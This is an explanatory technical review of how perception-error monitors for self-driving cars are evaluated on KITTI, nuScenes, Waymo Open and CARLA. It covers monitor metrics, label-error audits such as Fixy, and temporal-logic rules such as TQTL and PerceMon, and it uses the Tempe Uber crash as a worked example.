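# How well perception monitors catch errors on autonomous driving datasets and simulators

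## What does a perception monitor check, and how is its performance measured?

A perception monitor is a program that runs beside the object detector and tracker of a self-driving car and raises an alarm when their output is probably wrong. The detector finds objects in a camera image or a LiDAR scan (a cloud of distance measurements from a laser) and gives each one a box, a class such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score. Modern detectors are neural networks, and they can fail without any sign of an error. If the detector misses a pedestrian, nothing in its output shows the omission, and the rest of the software doesn't account for that person. Since about 2018, researchers have proposed monitors as a safeguard against such failures and have tested them mostly on public driving datasets, such as KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open, and in the driving simulator CARLA.

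### One pedestrian, from sensor to planner

In 2018 a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's output almost second by second. The car had one LiDAR unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. In a self-driving car, detectors turn the sensors' raw measurements into boxes around objects. A tracker then links each object's boxes across successive frames into a track with a single identity number. A planner predicts where each object will go and sets the car's speed and steering to avoid it.

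The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classed her as "vehicle". Using LiDAR, it classed her as "other" at 5.2 seconds and "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds. The class then alternated between the two for about a second and became "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds. Each change in the class of a single physical object is a class flip. These flips impaired the prediction of her path, because the software dropped an object's tracking history whenever its class changed, and without a history it mostly predicted that she would stay where she was. The software never classed her as a pedestrian, and it registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

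If the detectors had put no box on the woman, she would have been a missed object, and the tracker and planner would have received no detection of her. A "pedestrian" box on the empty brick path in the median would have been a ghost object. A box in the wrong place is a position error. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) puts the critical size of a position error at about 1 metre, which it equates with half a lane, although half a lane on this road was about 2 metres. *HOTA* (2020), a paper on scoring trackers, defines an identity switch as a tracker swapping the identities of objects, or losing a track and restarting it under a new identity. Something close to the second case happened at 5.2 seconds, when the software treated the LiDAR's object as new.

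False alarms also matter, including ghost objects, which the system detects but which aren't there. Uber's self-driving unit had programmed its car to delay braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because the engineers worried about unnecessary violent manoeuvres. In the Tempe crash, the car detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay used up most of the time left to brake.

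### What the monitors check

A logic-based monitor evaluates a formula about objects, space and time. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, ran such formulas in CARLA on the output of the YOLO detector and a tracker. One of them, in simplified notation, is

∀a: (P(a) > 0.8 ∧ inside(a)) ⇒ previous(∃b: b = a ∧ P(b) > 0.7)

where a and b are identity numbers, P is the confidence score, and inside(a) means that the box lies clear of the image's edges. In words, an object that the detector reports with confidence above 0.8, away from the edge, must also have been there one frame earlier with confidence above 0.7. The edge condition spares cars that drive into view. It does not spare a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, who breaks the rule although the detector has made no mistake. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements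 of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, give a rule against class flips: a new object must receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. On a KITTI sequence the detector SqueezeDet breaks this rule within three frames by turning a cyclist into a pedestrian. Where that is too strict, they suggest asking for the right class in at least four frames out of five.

Consistency-based monitors compare outputs that should agree, for example across frames. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, check for flicker, where a car has a box in the first and third frames but not in the second, though it was probably still there. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, look for class flips. An ordinary tracker tends to hide these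 because it joins only boxes of the same class, so when a car's label changes to van, it reports one departure and one arrival. Their monitor ignores classes when joining boxes, then compares the classes of the joined boxes. These checks overlap with logic-based monitoring, since a flicker or a class flip can be expressed about as well in a formula as in a few dozen lines of Python. Both approaches can check only objects that the detector has reported at some time, so they miss a pedestrian who never gets a box.

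A perception monitor can in principle detect errors by checking whether sensors agree. Kang and colleagues project the three-dimensional boxes of a LiDAR detector onto the camera image and count those that no camera box overlaps. A count above zero means that at least one of the two detectors is wrong, but doesn't show which. To find which parts are wrong, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, combine many such tests on the LiDAR detector, the camera detector and the module that merges their results. One version of their method searches for the smallest set of faults that would explain the test results. If both detectors miss the same pedestrian, however, they agree, and the monitor raises no alarm. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, add that cross-checks with other sensors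 suit tasks that involve geometry, and that simple sensor signals are of little use for checking only an object's class.

All of these are usually compared with the activation-based monitor, a learned model that predicts errors from the detector's internal signals. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) summarises the inner layers of the LiDAR detector CenterPoint with five statistics per channel, and trains a small network to predict from a few successive frames whether the detector has missed an object. Such a monitor needs no hand-written rules, but training it requires many labelled errors.

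### Why a test needs labels or a human eye

Ground truth is the field's term for the correct answer, which in practice is usually a set of boxes that human annotators have drawn. A monitor has no ground truth on the road. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) contrasts this with ordinary software monitoring, where the monitor can read the system's true state and compare it with the specification. A perception monitor has no independent record of whether a person is standing in the road, because that is what the detector is there to establish. Every check above is therefore indirect. It detects an inconsistency, which can occur even when the detector is right.

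Testing a monitor requires knowing which of the detector's outputs are wrong. With labelled data, experimenters can compare the detector's output with the labels to find its natural errors (those it makes on unaltered data), then check which ones the monitor flagged. They can also insert errors into correct labels, as Chen and colleagues did on KITTI, so they know every injected error from the start. A third option is to inspect the monitor's alarms by hand. Kang and colleagues drew 50 alarms at random for each of their checks and judged whether the model's output was wrong. Chen and colleagues also inspected the alarms that their monitor raised on real detections.

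Inspecting alarms takes little work, but it shows only how many alarms were right, not how many errors the monitor missed, because nobody examined the frames without an alarm. Neither study reports how many natural errors were missed.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

Suppose that a monitor watches 10,000 labelled frames, and that the detector makes an error in 1,000 of them. The counts are invented.

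| | Frames with an error | Clean frames | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No alarm | 910 | 8,990 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose a perception system makes errors on 1,000 of 10,000 frames, and its monitor flags 100 frames, 90 of which contain errors. Monitor precision is the share of alarms that correspond to an actual error, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Monitor recall is the share of actual errors that trigger an alarm, here 90 out of 1,000, or 9%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean frames that the monitor flags, here 10 out of 9,000, or about 0.1%. Despite its high precision, this monitor misses about ten errors for every one it catches. Plain accuracy hides these misses, because the monitor classifies 90.8% of frames correctly, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would still score 90%.

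Precision also depends on how common errors are in the data. If only 100 of 10,000 frames contain an error, the same monitor, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, catches 9 errors and raises 11 false alarms, so its precision falls from 90% to 45%. Precision on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to precision on another with a better or worse detector.

Many monitors produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the user picks the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty frame scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yatbaz and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.704 for their best monitor on nuScenes, but to catch 95% of the faulty frames, it has to flag 75.9% of the clean ones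 as well. Since 918 of the 6,019 test frames are faulty, its precision at that threshold works out at about 18%, barely above the 15% that flagging frames at random would give. Recall alone can also mislead. Their simplest baseline, which raises an alarm when the detector's highest confidence score is low, reaches a recall of 98.4% but flags 99% of the clean frames.

"Recall" can describe either the detector or the monitor. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) reports that person recall on a collection of everyday photographs rises from 64.3% to 84.5% when its monitor rejects doubtful images at a 5% false-alarm rate. The 84.5% is the detector's recall on the images the monitor let through, not the share of errors the monitor caught.

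### What counts as one error

All these measures are proportions, so their values depend on what the experimenters count. Suppose a detector running at 10 frames per second misses a pedestrian for 20 frames in a row, and the monitor raises its only alarm in the twentieth. Monitor recall is 1 in 20, or 5%, if they count boxes or frames, but 100% if they count tracks or events (an event is one uninterrupted error). Neither figure measures the delay before the alarm, during which a car travelling at the Tempe vehicle's 44 miles per hour would cover about 37 metres.

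Many recent studies score monitors frame by frame. *LFA* (2026), which presents an activation-based monitor for camera detectors, labels a frame faulty if the detector misses even one object, so a frame with nine of ten cars found is as faulty as one with none found. It uses this strict rule because older labels, based on detection quality averaged over classes, could hide individual missed objects. Scoring by frame also gives a monitor credit for an alarm unrelated to the error, such as when it reacts to a harmless shadow on the left of the image and the detector happens to have missed a cyclist on the right.

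Counting missed objects requires a rule for when a box matches a label. *LFA* requires an intersection over union of at least 0.5, meaning that the area common to both boxes must be at least half of the area they cover together. Two boxes of equal size fail this test if one is shifted sideways by just over a third of its width. Yatbaz and colleagues accept any box of the right class whose centre lies within 3 metres on the ground. If a pedestrian's box is a metre to one side of her, as the camera sees it, it is correct under the 3-metre rule but counts as two errors under the overlap rule, a missed object where she is and a ghost object where she is not. Buerkle and colleagues also point out this double counting.

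Scores for trackers have a similar weakness. The widely used MOTA score adds up missed objects, ghost objects and identity switches, divides the sum by the number of true boxes and subtracts the result from one. The pedestrian missed for 20 frames adds 20 errors, while an identity switch adds only one, even though the loss of tracking history did so much harm in Tempe. *Local Metrics for Multi-Object Tracking* (2021) says the score's most critical flaw is that detection errors far outweigh identity switches.

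False alarms need the same scrutiny, because a given rate per frame can produce very different numbers of separate alarms. At 10 frames per second, an hour of driving contains 36,000 frames. If nearly all of them are error-free, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 360 flagged frames an hour. If those frames are scattered singly, a car that brakes at every alarm would brake every ten seconds on average. If each alarm lasts for 30 frames, there are only 12 alarms an hour, and the car would brake about once every five minutes.

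### Replay and closed loop

Most published tests are replay evaluations, in which the monitor runs on recorded data and cannot affect what happens next. In a closed-loop evaluation, normally run in a simulator, the vehicle reacts to the perception system's output and to the monitor's alarms.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, scored one monitor in both ways. They proposed three measures, which *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) later adopted: safety gain (the hazard the monitor removes), residual hazard (the hazard that remains) and availability cost (how much driving the monitor prevents). In their CARLA scenario, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars in front of a vehicle with a YOLOv5 detector. The monitor stops the vehicle when image contrast is too low or the detector's bounding boxes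 are inconsistent between consecutive frames. Over 53 runs with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare, the frame-by-frame scores imply a monitor recall of about 76% and a false-alarm rate of about 9%.

The same monitor looks far worse when it is scored by accidents. Without it, the car would have hit the pedestrian in 15% of the runs. The monitor prevented half of these collisions, but it cut the car's running time by 80%. Part of that loss comes from the set-up, because any emergency stop ended the run. A false alarm early in a run lost the rest of its 220 frames, whereas a car that could drive on afterwards would lose less time.

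## What do the datasets and simulators contain, and how reliable are their labels?

The dataset determines which monitors an experimenter can test. Checking for flicker requires closely spaced frames, and checking sensors against each other requires a camera and a LiDAR that cover the same stretch of road. Measuring a monitor's recall also requires labelled frames.

### Sensors, frame rates and track identities

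KITTI is the oldest dataset in common use. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues recorded six hours of daylight driving around Karlsruhe on five days in autumn 2011 and released about a quarter of it (*Vision meets Robotics*). *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) presents 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, picked by hand from 15 hours of driving for their dense traffic, rare objects or risky situations. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) presents Waymo Open, which has 1,150 scenes of the same length. CARLA is a simulator, so it has no fixed content. The experimenter sets up the traffic and virtual sensors and reads the correct labels from the simulator's state.

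| | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo Open | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 4 forward cameras, 1 LiDAR | 6 cameras, 5 radars, 1 LiDAR | 5 cameras, 5 LiDARs | Cameras, LiDARs and radars of the user's choice |
| Location | Karlsruhe | Boston, Singapore | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | Virtual towns |
| Amount of driving | About 1.5 hours | 5.5 hours | 6.4 hours at first release | No fixed limit |
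| Sensor frames per second | 10 | Cameras 12, radars 13, LiDAR 20 | 10 | Set by the user |
| Labelled frames per second | 10 | 2 | 10 | Every simulated frame |
| Track identities in the labels | Yes | Yes | Yes, separately for camera and LiDAR | Yes |

Experimenters need track identities in the labels to distinguish a class flip from one object leaving and another arriving, and to count errors by track instead of by frame. Track identities also let them measure how long errors last. Caesar and colleagues measure how long a tracker takes to first report an object and the length of the longest gap in that object's track, since many brief gaps may be more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds. Both measures would also suit monitors.

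According to KITTI's *Object Tracking Evaluation (2D bounding-boxes)*, annotators labelled eight classes, but the tracking benchmark scores only cars and pedestrians because the other classes have too few examples. The flip from cyclist to pedestrian that Hekmatnejad and colleagues found in SqueezeDet's output therefore involves a class that the benchmark doesn't score.

Rules with time limits also depend on the right frame rate. KITTI's laser scanner turns ten times a second and triggers the cameras on each turn. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assumed 25 frames per second when they tabulated that sequence, so their six frames span 0.2 seconds at the assumed rate and 0.5 seconds at the actual one. The class flip appears at either rate, but a rule that allows one second to reach a correct class would allow about 25 frames without one at the assumed rate and about 10 at the actual rate.

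Monitor studies also use two smaller or simpler datasets, Berkeley DeepDrive and Lyft Level 5, and the LGSVL simulator. Berkeley DeepDrive holds about 1,000 hours of camera video in 100,000 clips, but its main set of bounding boxes covers only one image per clip, so it can be used for checks on single images but not for checks over time. Lyft Level 5 has 2.5 hours of LiDAR and camera data from Palo Alto in the nuScenes format, with roughly five labelled frames per second. LGSVL, which LG stopped developing in 2022, supplies exact labels much as CARLA does.

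The simulators' labels contain no human errors, but they list every object in the scene, even a pedestrian hidden behind a building. The experimenter therefore has to decide which objects the sensors could have detected, and that decision changes how many objects count as missed.

### The gap between labelled frames

In their 2020 study, Kang and colleagues ran two checks on nuScenes, one for agreement between LiDAR and camera and one for three boxes overlapping on a single vehicle. They left out their flicker check because two frames per second were too few for it. At 10 frames per second, a car that disappears and returns across three frames does so in 0.2 seconds, which few real cars can do. At 2 frames per second it takes a full second, long enough for a car to pass behind a lorry, so a flicker is much weaker evidence of an error. Most genuine flickers would also fall between frames,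 since a detection gap of 0.1 seconds contains a labelled frame only about one time in five.

Linking boxes across frames also becomes harder. An oncoming car at 50 kilometres per hour moves nearly 7 metres between labelled frames, which is more than its own length, so its successive boxes on the ground do not overlap. A monitor that links boxes by overlap would record one car leaving and another arriving.

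nuScenes does include the frames in between, without labels. An experimenter can run the detector on all of them and pass the dense output to the monitor, and the flicker check then works as its designers intended. Without labels for those frames, however, inspection of the alarms by hand can give only monitor precision, not recall.

One remedy is to fill in the missing labels by interpolation. Caesar and colleagues report from a preliminary analysis that labels at 2 Hz (two per second) hold up when interpolated to 10 or 20 Hz. The arithmetic supports them. For an object with acceleration of at most a, a straight line between two labelled positions T seconds apart is wrong by at most

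aT²/8

A car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, is therefore at most 0.25 metres from its interpolated position when T is half a second. nuScenes computes position and size errors for detections within 2 metres of the true centre, so an error of this size hardly matters there.

Interpolation recovers an object's position but not whether the sensors could see it. A pedestrian labelled in two successive labelled frames may have been behind a van in between, and the interpolated box would then count as a missed detection even though no sensor had picked the pedestrian up. Someone who appears and disappears within half a second may have no label at all. Even with interpolation, the time an object first appeared is known at best to within half a second, which matters in any test of how early a monitor warns.

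Running a monitor on the intermediate frames creates two further complications. First, each camera takes 12 images for every 20 LiDAR scans, so some scans have no matching image, and a check between sensors must compare measurements from slightly different moments. Second, detectors on nuScenes tend to merge recent scans. The benchmark lets them use the last half-second of data, and the average precision of Caesar and colleagues' LiDAR baseline rose from 21.9% to 28.8% when it used ten scans instead of one. If such a detector runs on every scan, two successive outputs share nine of their ten scans. A missed object will then tend to stay missed, which alone may make flicker rarer.

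### Waymo Open

Waymo Open avoids the problem of sparse labels because its annotators labelled ten frames per second, with track identities. They labelled the LiDAR data and the camera images separately, so neither set of boxes is a projection of the other. In principle, this makes it the best of the three recorded datasets for checks over time and between sensors.

Waymo's Perception dataset has grown since its first release. Waymo now lists 2,030 segments of 20 seconds, with LiDAR boxes in 1,200 of them and camera boxes in 1,000. It links the camera box and the LiDAR box of the same object only for pedestrians and cyclists, so researchers studying vehicles have to match the boxes themselves. According to Waymo's *Perception* page, object IDs do not carry over between cameras, so a car that passes from the front view to the side view gets a new ID. Labels for individual LiDAR points, as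 opposed to boxes, come at only 2 Hz here too.

There appear to be no published figures for monitor recall on Waymo Open. Results from KITTI or nuScenes are a poor substitute because the sensors, labelling rules and cities all differ.

### Objects that annotators leave out on purpose

Some real objects have no label because the dataset's rules exclude them. KITTI's annotators labelled only objects in the camera's view, although the laser scanner covers 360 degrees. If a LiDAR detector correctly reports a car behind the vehicle, an evaluation that doesn't exclude objects outside the camera's view counts that detection as a false positive. KITTI also has "don't care" regions, where objects have no individual labels.

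Waymo Open has "No Label Zones", such as the far side of a highway, and users of its scoring code are asked to mark which detections overlap one. Its LiDAR labels stop at 75 metres, while its camera labels cover every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist visible in the image. A distant car can therefore have a camera box but no LiDAR box even when both sets of labels are correct.

In nuScenes an object gets a label only if at least one LiDAR or radar point falls on it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues treated the nuScenes labels as a detector's output and tested the rule that a car driving towards the vehicle must also exist in the previous frame. In one scene the labels broke this rule because an oncoming car that was visible in the camera image had no LiDAR points and no label until the next frame. If a camera detector had reported the car as soon as it was visible, the correct detection would have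 been counted as a ghost object.

They also describe the reverse case, in another nuScenes scene where a car passes behind a second car for two frames. Its labelled box remains, although the box contains no LiDAR points and the camera cannot see the car. They accept that a tracker might be right to keep the box, but a detector tested against this label would be marked as missing an object it could not have detected.

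### How a label error changes a monitor's score

Annotators also overlook objects by accident, and the effect on a monitor's score depends on whether the detector found them. Suppose the annotators missed a parked car. If the detector found it, the detection counts as a false positive, and a monitor that correctly stayed silent appears to have missed an error. If the detector also missed the car, comparing its output with the labels shows no error, so a correct alarm would count as a false one.

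An invented example shows the size of the effect. According to the labels, a detector makes 1,000 errors, and its monitor catches 300 of them and raises 100 false alarms, so the monitor's recall is 30% and its precision is 75%. Now suppose the annotators overlooked 300 objects. The detector found 200 of these, and the monitor rightly raised no alarm for them. The detector missed the other 100, and the monitor flagged 50 of those misses.

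| | True count | Count according to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Detector errors | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Errors caught | 300 | 250 |
| False alarms | 100 | 150 |
| Monitor recall | 30% | 23% |
| Monitor precision | 75% | 62.5% |

Here the label errors make the monitor look worse, but they can also make it look better. If the monitor had flagged none of the 100 objects that both the detector and the annotators missed, those failures would not have been counted. This could plausibly happen, because people and detectors probably struggle with many of the same objects, such as distant, briefly visible or half-hidden ones.

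An unlabelled car that stays in view for 10 seconds adds one apparent ghost if the test counts tracks, but 100 if it counts boxes at 10 Hz. Label errors affect activation-based monitors in training as well as in the final score, so these monitors partly learn to predict where annotators make mistakes.

### What audits of the labels have found

The most direct evidence on label reliability comes from *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022). Kang, Arechiga and colleagues searched the 46 validation scenes of Lyft Level 5 by hand and found label errors in 32 (70%), although a leading commercial vendor had produced and vetted the labels. The errors included unlabelled vehicles, some of them moving and within 20 metres of the recording car.

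The authors built a tool, Fixy, to find such omissions with less labour. It uses a LiDAR detector's boxes, linked into tracks, and discards every track that overlaps a human label. What remains is either a ghost object or a real object that the annotators missed. To separate the two, Fixy scores how plausible each track is, using the spread of box volumes and speeds that it has learned from existing labels. The paper gives the example of a truck with two boxes, whose volumes have probability scores of 0.37 and 0.39 and whose speed has a score of 0.21. The track's score is the average of the logarithms:

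(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17

A higher score means that an object is more likely to be real and missing from the labels. The method applies consistency-based monitoring to the annotators' work, treating a steady, car-sized track that nobody labelled as evidence of a labelling error. The tool can also search for detector errors.

On Lyft, 69% of Fixy's ten highest-ranked candidates per scene were real omissions. A hand-written consistency check from the 2020 study reached 39% with its candidates ordered by the detector's confidence and 32% with them in random order. Fixy's top ten included at least one error in each of the 32 scenes that had errors.

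The Fixy paper could not measure recall on Lyft because the dataset had too many errors to count box by box. It instead reports an exhaustive audit of one 15-second scene from its authors' own organisation's data. The annotators had missed 24 tracks in that scene entirely, and Fixy ranked 18 of them (75%) among its top ten candidates for each class. The paper's authors believe this result reflects the larger dataset, but one scene is weak evidence for that. Fixy also can't propose an object that both the annotators and its detector missed.

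One of the omissions was a motorcycle that passed close to the recording car and was visible for less than a second. The vendor's annotators missed it, and so did the organisation's first internal audit. A search for single boxes missing from otherwise labelled tracks found only one example in the two datasets, so annotators evidently tend to miss whole objects rather than single frames. This can distort tests of monitors that check for consistency over time. When a good detector follows an unlabelled object steadily, a flicker check has nothing to flag, but the comparison with the labels counts the whole track as an error that the monitor failed to catch.

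The Lyft figure counts scenes with at least one error, so it doesn't estimate the share of objects without a label, and it wasn't measured on KITTI, nuScenes or Waymo Open. Caesar et al. (nuScenes) and Sun et al. (Waymo Open) both describe several rounds of checking by expert or trained annotators. This is some reassurance, but Lyft's labels had also been professionally checked and still contained errors.

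Labels can also have the wrong class, and consistency checks seem worse at finding these errors. In 2020 Kang and colleagues bought labels for 1,000 random frames of a street video from Scale AI, a labelling company that several self-driving firms use. They checked all 469 boxes by hand and found that every box was in the right place, but 32 (about 7%) had the wrong class. A check that each object keeps the same class across frames caught only 4 of the 32. This check can't catch an annotator who labels a van as a car every time, and random frames give few chances to compare labels for the same object. The audit covered only the boxes that Scale AI returned, so it doesn't measure how often objects had no box.

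KITTI's labels include a grade for how much of each object is hidden, such as "partly occluded" or "largely occluded". Hekmatnejad and colleagues searched the 21 training sequences for cars with a doubtful "largely occluded" grade, using a logic rule that if an object far from the image's edge disappears, another object must be in a position to hide it. They found inconsistencies in 17 sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, a check with this rule flagged three frames in under two seconds. In each, a car's grade changes from partly to largely occluded between one frame and the next, with no visible reason.

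These errors are in the grades, and the boxes themselves may be accurate. Wrong grades can still change a monitor's score, because KITTI's easier difficulty levels exclude heavily hidden objects. If a car has the wrong grade, the evaluation may not count a detector's failure to report it, and would then score an alarm about that failure as false.

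## What have the studies of temporal-logic monitors measured?

The rule that exposed KITTI's doubtful occlusion grades comes from a line of research that began in 2018 and has produced three closely related logics. Its studies report whether a detector's output satisfies a rule and how long the check takes. The results described below do not include a monitor's recall, precision or false-alarm rate, so they do not show how many perception errors such a monitor would catch.

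### Three logics for a detector's output

Engineers have long used temporal logic to check signals such as a vehicle's speed. The older logics need a fixed number of signals, but the number of objects a detector lists changes from frame to frame. Hekmatnejad and colleagues credit Adel Dokhanchi and co-workers with identifying this limitation in 2018 and developing Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) to address it.

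A TQTL formula can refer to "some object" or "every object" in a frame, however many there are. Logicians call this quantifying over objects. A simple example is

◇ ∃a ∃b: (a ≠ b ∧ C(a) = C(b))

where a and b are identity numbers, C is the class, and ◇ means "in this frame or a later one". In words, at some point the detector reports two different objects of the same class. SqueezeDet's output for the six KITTI frames with the class flip satisfies this formula at once, because the first frame contains two pedestrians. Going by the coordinates that Hekmatnejad and colleagues print, however, one of these pedestrians lies entirely inside the cyclist's box. It is probably the rider, whom the detector boxed twice. The formula is true all the same.

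TQTL can also freeze a time, which means storing the moment at which the monitor picked an object, so that the formula can compare later frames with it. Without its exception for low frame rates, one of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' rules amounts to

□ ∀a@x: □ ∀b: ((b = a ∧ t − x ≤ 2) ⇒ P(b) ≥ 0.9 · P(a))

Here □ means "in this frame and every later one", @x stores the time at which the monitor picks object a, t is the time of the frame being checked, and P is the confidence score. P(a) keeps its value from time x, so the formula needs a second name, b, for the same object in later frames. The formula requires that an object's confidence not fall by more than a tenth within two seconds. The KITTI cyclist breaks this rule one frame after the start, when its confidence drops from 0.75 to 0.57. If the detector had lost the cyclist altogether, there would have been no b to check, and the rule would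 have held.

TQTL has no operations on the regions that boxes cover. Spatio-temporal Quality Logic (STQL), from Hekmatnejad's doctoral thesis of 2021, adds them, and so does Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which followed in 2022, with a journal version in 2024. A simplified STPL rule that compares boxes is

□ ∀a@x: □ ∀b: ((b = a ∧ 1 ≤ f − x ≤ 3) ⇒ area(box(a) ∩ box(b)) ≥ 0.1 · area(box(b)))

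where x now stores a frame number and f is the number of the frame under examination. In words, in each of the next three frames, at least a tenth of an object's new box must lie inside its old one, so an object cannot jump across the image. STPL can also form the intersection or union of one object's boxes over several frames. The STQL grammar that Balakrishnan and colleagues print for PerceMon has no such operation.

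The logics also differ in what a check returns. TQTL returns a number called the quality value, which is positive if the output satisfies the rule. If a rule requires a confidence above 0.6, a confidence of 0.57 scores −0.03, while a wrong class scores minus infinity. STPL, and STQL as PerceMon defines it, return only true or false. An experimenter could use the quality value as a monitor's score and, with labels, could compute an AUROC from it.

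### The cyclist on KITTI

One example recurs in these researchers' publications. A car is following a cyclist, and the software has to know that it is a cyclist in order to predict the path properly. *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles* (2023), a patent on TQTL, gives the rule as

□ ∀a@x: ((C(x,a) = cyclist ∧ P(x,a) > 0.7) ⇒ □ y: (x ≤ y ≤ x+5 ⇒ (C(y,a) = cyclist ∧ P(y,a) > 0.6)))

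where C(y,a) and P(y,a) are the class and confidence of object a in frame y. In words, if the detector reports a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it must still report the same object as a cyclist, with confidence above 0.6, in each of the next five frames.

The inventors ran SqueezeDet on a KITTI recording, and its output broke the rule. In frames 84 and 85, the output has a pedestrian in place of the cyclist. They then relaxed the rule to also accept a pedestrian with confidence above 0.6 whose box centre lies within 40 pixels of the cyclist's earlier position. The same output satisfies the relaxed rule.

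SqueezeDet calls the cyclist a pedestrian in both checks, and the verdicts differ only because the inventors' relaxed rule tolerates that error. They justify the relaxed rule by saying that a motion predictor may be able to cope with a cyclist whose label changes to pedestrian and back. Uber's software in Tempe could not, so the strict rule would have been right for that car. The relaxed rule can also hide a worse error. If the detector loses a cyclist riding past a real pedestrian, the pedestrian's box may be close enough to satisfy the rule.

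Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, present the same pair of rules and remark that the requirement needs no ground truth. It needs no ground-truth boxes or classes, but TQTL assumes that every object keeps one identity number, so its inventors matched the objects across frames by hand. If an automatic tracker gave the cyclist a new number, that would break the strict rule even if the detector had labelled it a cyclist throughout.

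Hekmatnejad and colleagues list every class, confidence and box for six KITTI frames, so readers can apply both versions by hand. The check starts in frame 0.

| Frame | Output for the cyclist | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cyclist, 0.75 | Holds | Holds |
| 1 | Cyclist, 0.57 | Broken | Broken |
| 2 | Pedestrian, 0.65 | Broken | Holds |
| 3 | Cyclist, 0.59, and a second box, pedestrian, 0.72 | Broken | Holds |
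| 4 | Pedestrian, 0.80 | Broken | Holds |
| 5 | Cyclist, 0.62, and a second box, pedestrian, 0.68 | Holds | Holds |

The relaxed rule fails only in frame 1, where the detector has the right class and a plausible box but its confidence is 0.03 too low. The rule holds in frames 2 and 4, where the class is wrong. In frame 3 it holds only because the detector has boxed the rider a second time, as a pedestrian. As an alarm for wrong classes, the relaxed rule would therefore miss both errors on this clip and raise one false alarm, while the strict rule would catch both errors and raise two false alarms. Six frames chosen to illustrate a logic can't establish rates of misses or false alarms, and slightly different constants would change the verdicts. But the clip shows that, on real detections, a rule can be violated when the class is right and hold when the class is wrong.

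### PerceMon in CARLA

PerceMon checks formulas while the detector runs, receiving one frame at a time and keeping only as many as the formula needs. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested it in two CARLA scenes of a kind in which detectors often fail. In one, a cyclist tries to cross a poorly lit road after sunset. In the other, a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly crosses in front of the car. YOLO detected the objects, and DeepSORT, a tracker of the SORT family, assigned them ID numbers. The researchers also added vehicles to put more objects in view.

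Balakrishnan and colleagues monitored two rules. "Consistent detections", described in the first section, requires any object detected with confidence above 0.8, away from the image's edges, to have been detected one frame earlier with confidence above 0.7. "Smooth object trajectories" requires an object's successive boxes to overlap. Their results table gives only computation times, all below a millisecond per frame. They don't report the monitor's recall, precision or false-alarm rate, how often either rule was broken, or whether YOLO missed the cyclist at all. CARLA supplies correct labels for every frame, so they could have compared the monitor's alarms with YOLO's actual errors.

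Five invented frames show what the first rule can detect. The numbers are confidence scores, a dash means the detector reports no box, and all the boxes lie well inside the image. Both cars were already in view before frame 1, each with a confidence of 0.90.

| Frame | Car that vanishes and returns | Car that returns with low confidence | Pedestrian the detector never finds | Pedestrian who steps out from behind a van |
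|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | – | – (hidden) |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | – | – (hidden) |
| 3 | – | – | – | – (hidden) |
| 4 | 0.90, alarm | 0.75 | – | 0.85, alarm |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.85 | – | 0.90 |

The detector loses the first car in frame 3, but the monitor raises the alarm in frame 4, when the detector has already found the car again. The rule applies only to objects in the current frame, so it doesn't cover the missing car in frame 3. In frame 4 the car is back, and the monitor finds that it has no predecessor in frame 3. If the car never came back, the monitor would not raise an alarm.

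The second car disappears for just as long, but the rule misses the gap. In frame 4 the car's confidence is 0.75, too low for the rule to apply. In frame 5 the rule applies, but the car's confidence in frame 4 was high enough to satisfy it. A detector could plausibly recover a half-hidden object this way.

The monitor raises no alarm when the detector misses a pedestrian entirely, but it raises a false alarm when a correctly detected pedestrian steps out from behind a van. An automatic response to that false alarm, such as discarding the new detection as unreliable, would make matters worse.

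As printed, the formula never raises an alarm for an object that leaves the view, so the condition about the image's edges helps only with objects that enter. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead describe the condition as a filter for objects that leave. Their second CARLA scene contains a pedestrian much like the one behind the van. An alarm in that scene could mean that YOLO had lost the pedestrian for a frame or had just detected the pedestrian for the first time, and a count of alarms would not distinguish the two.

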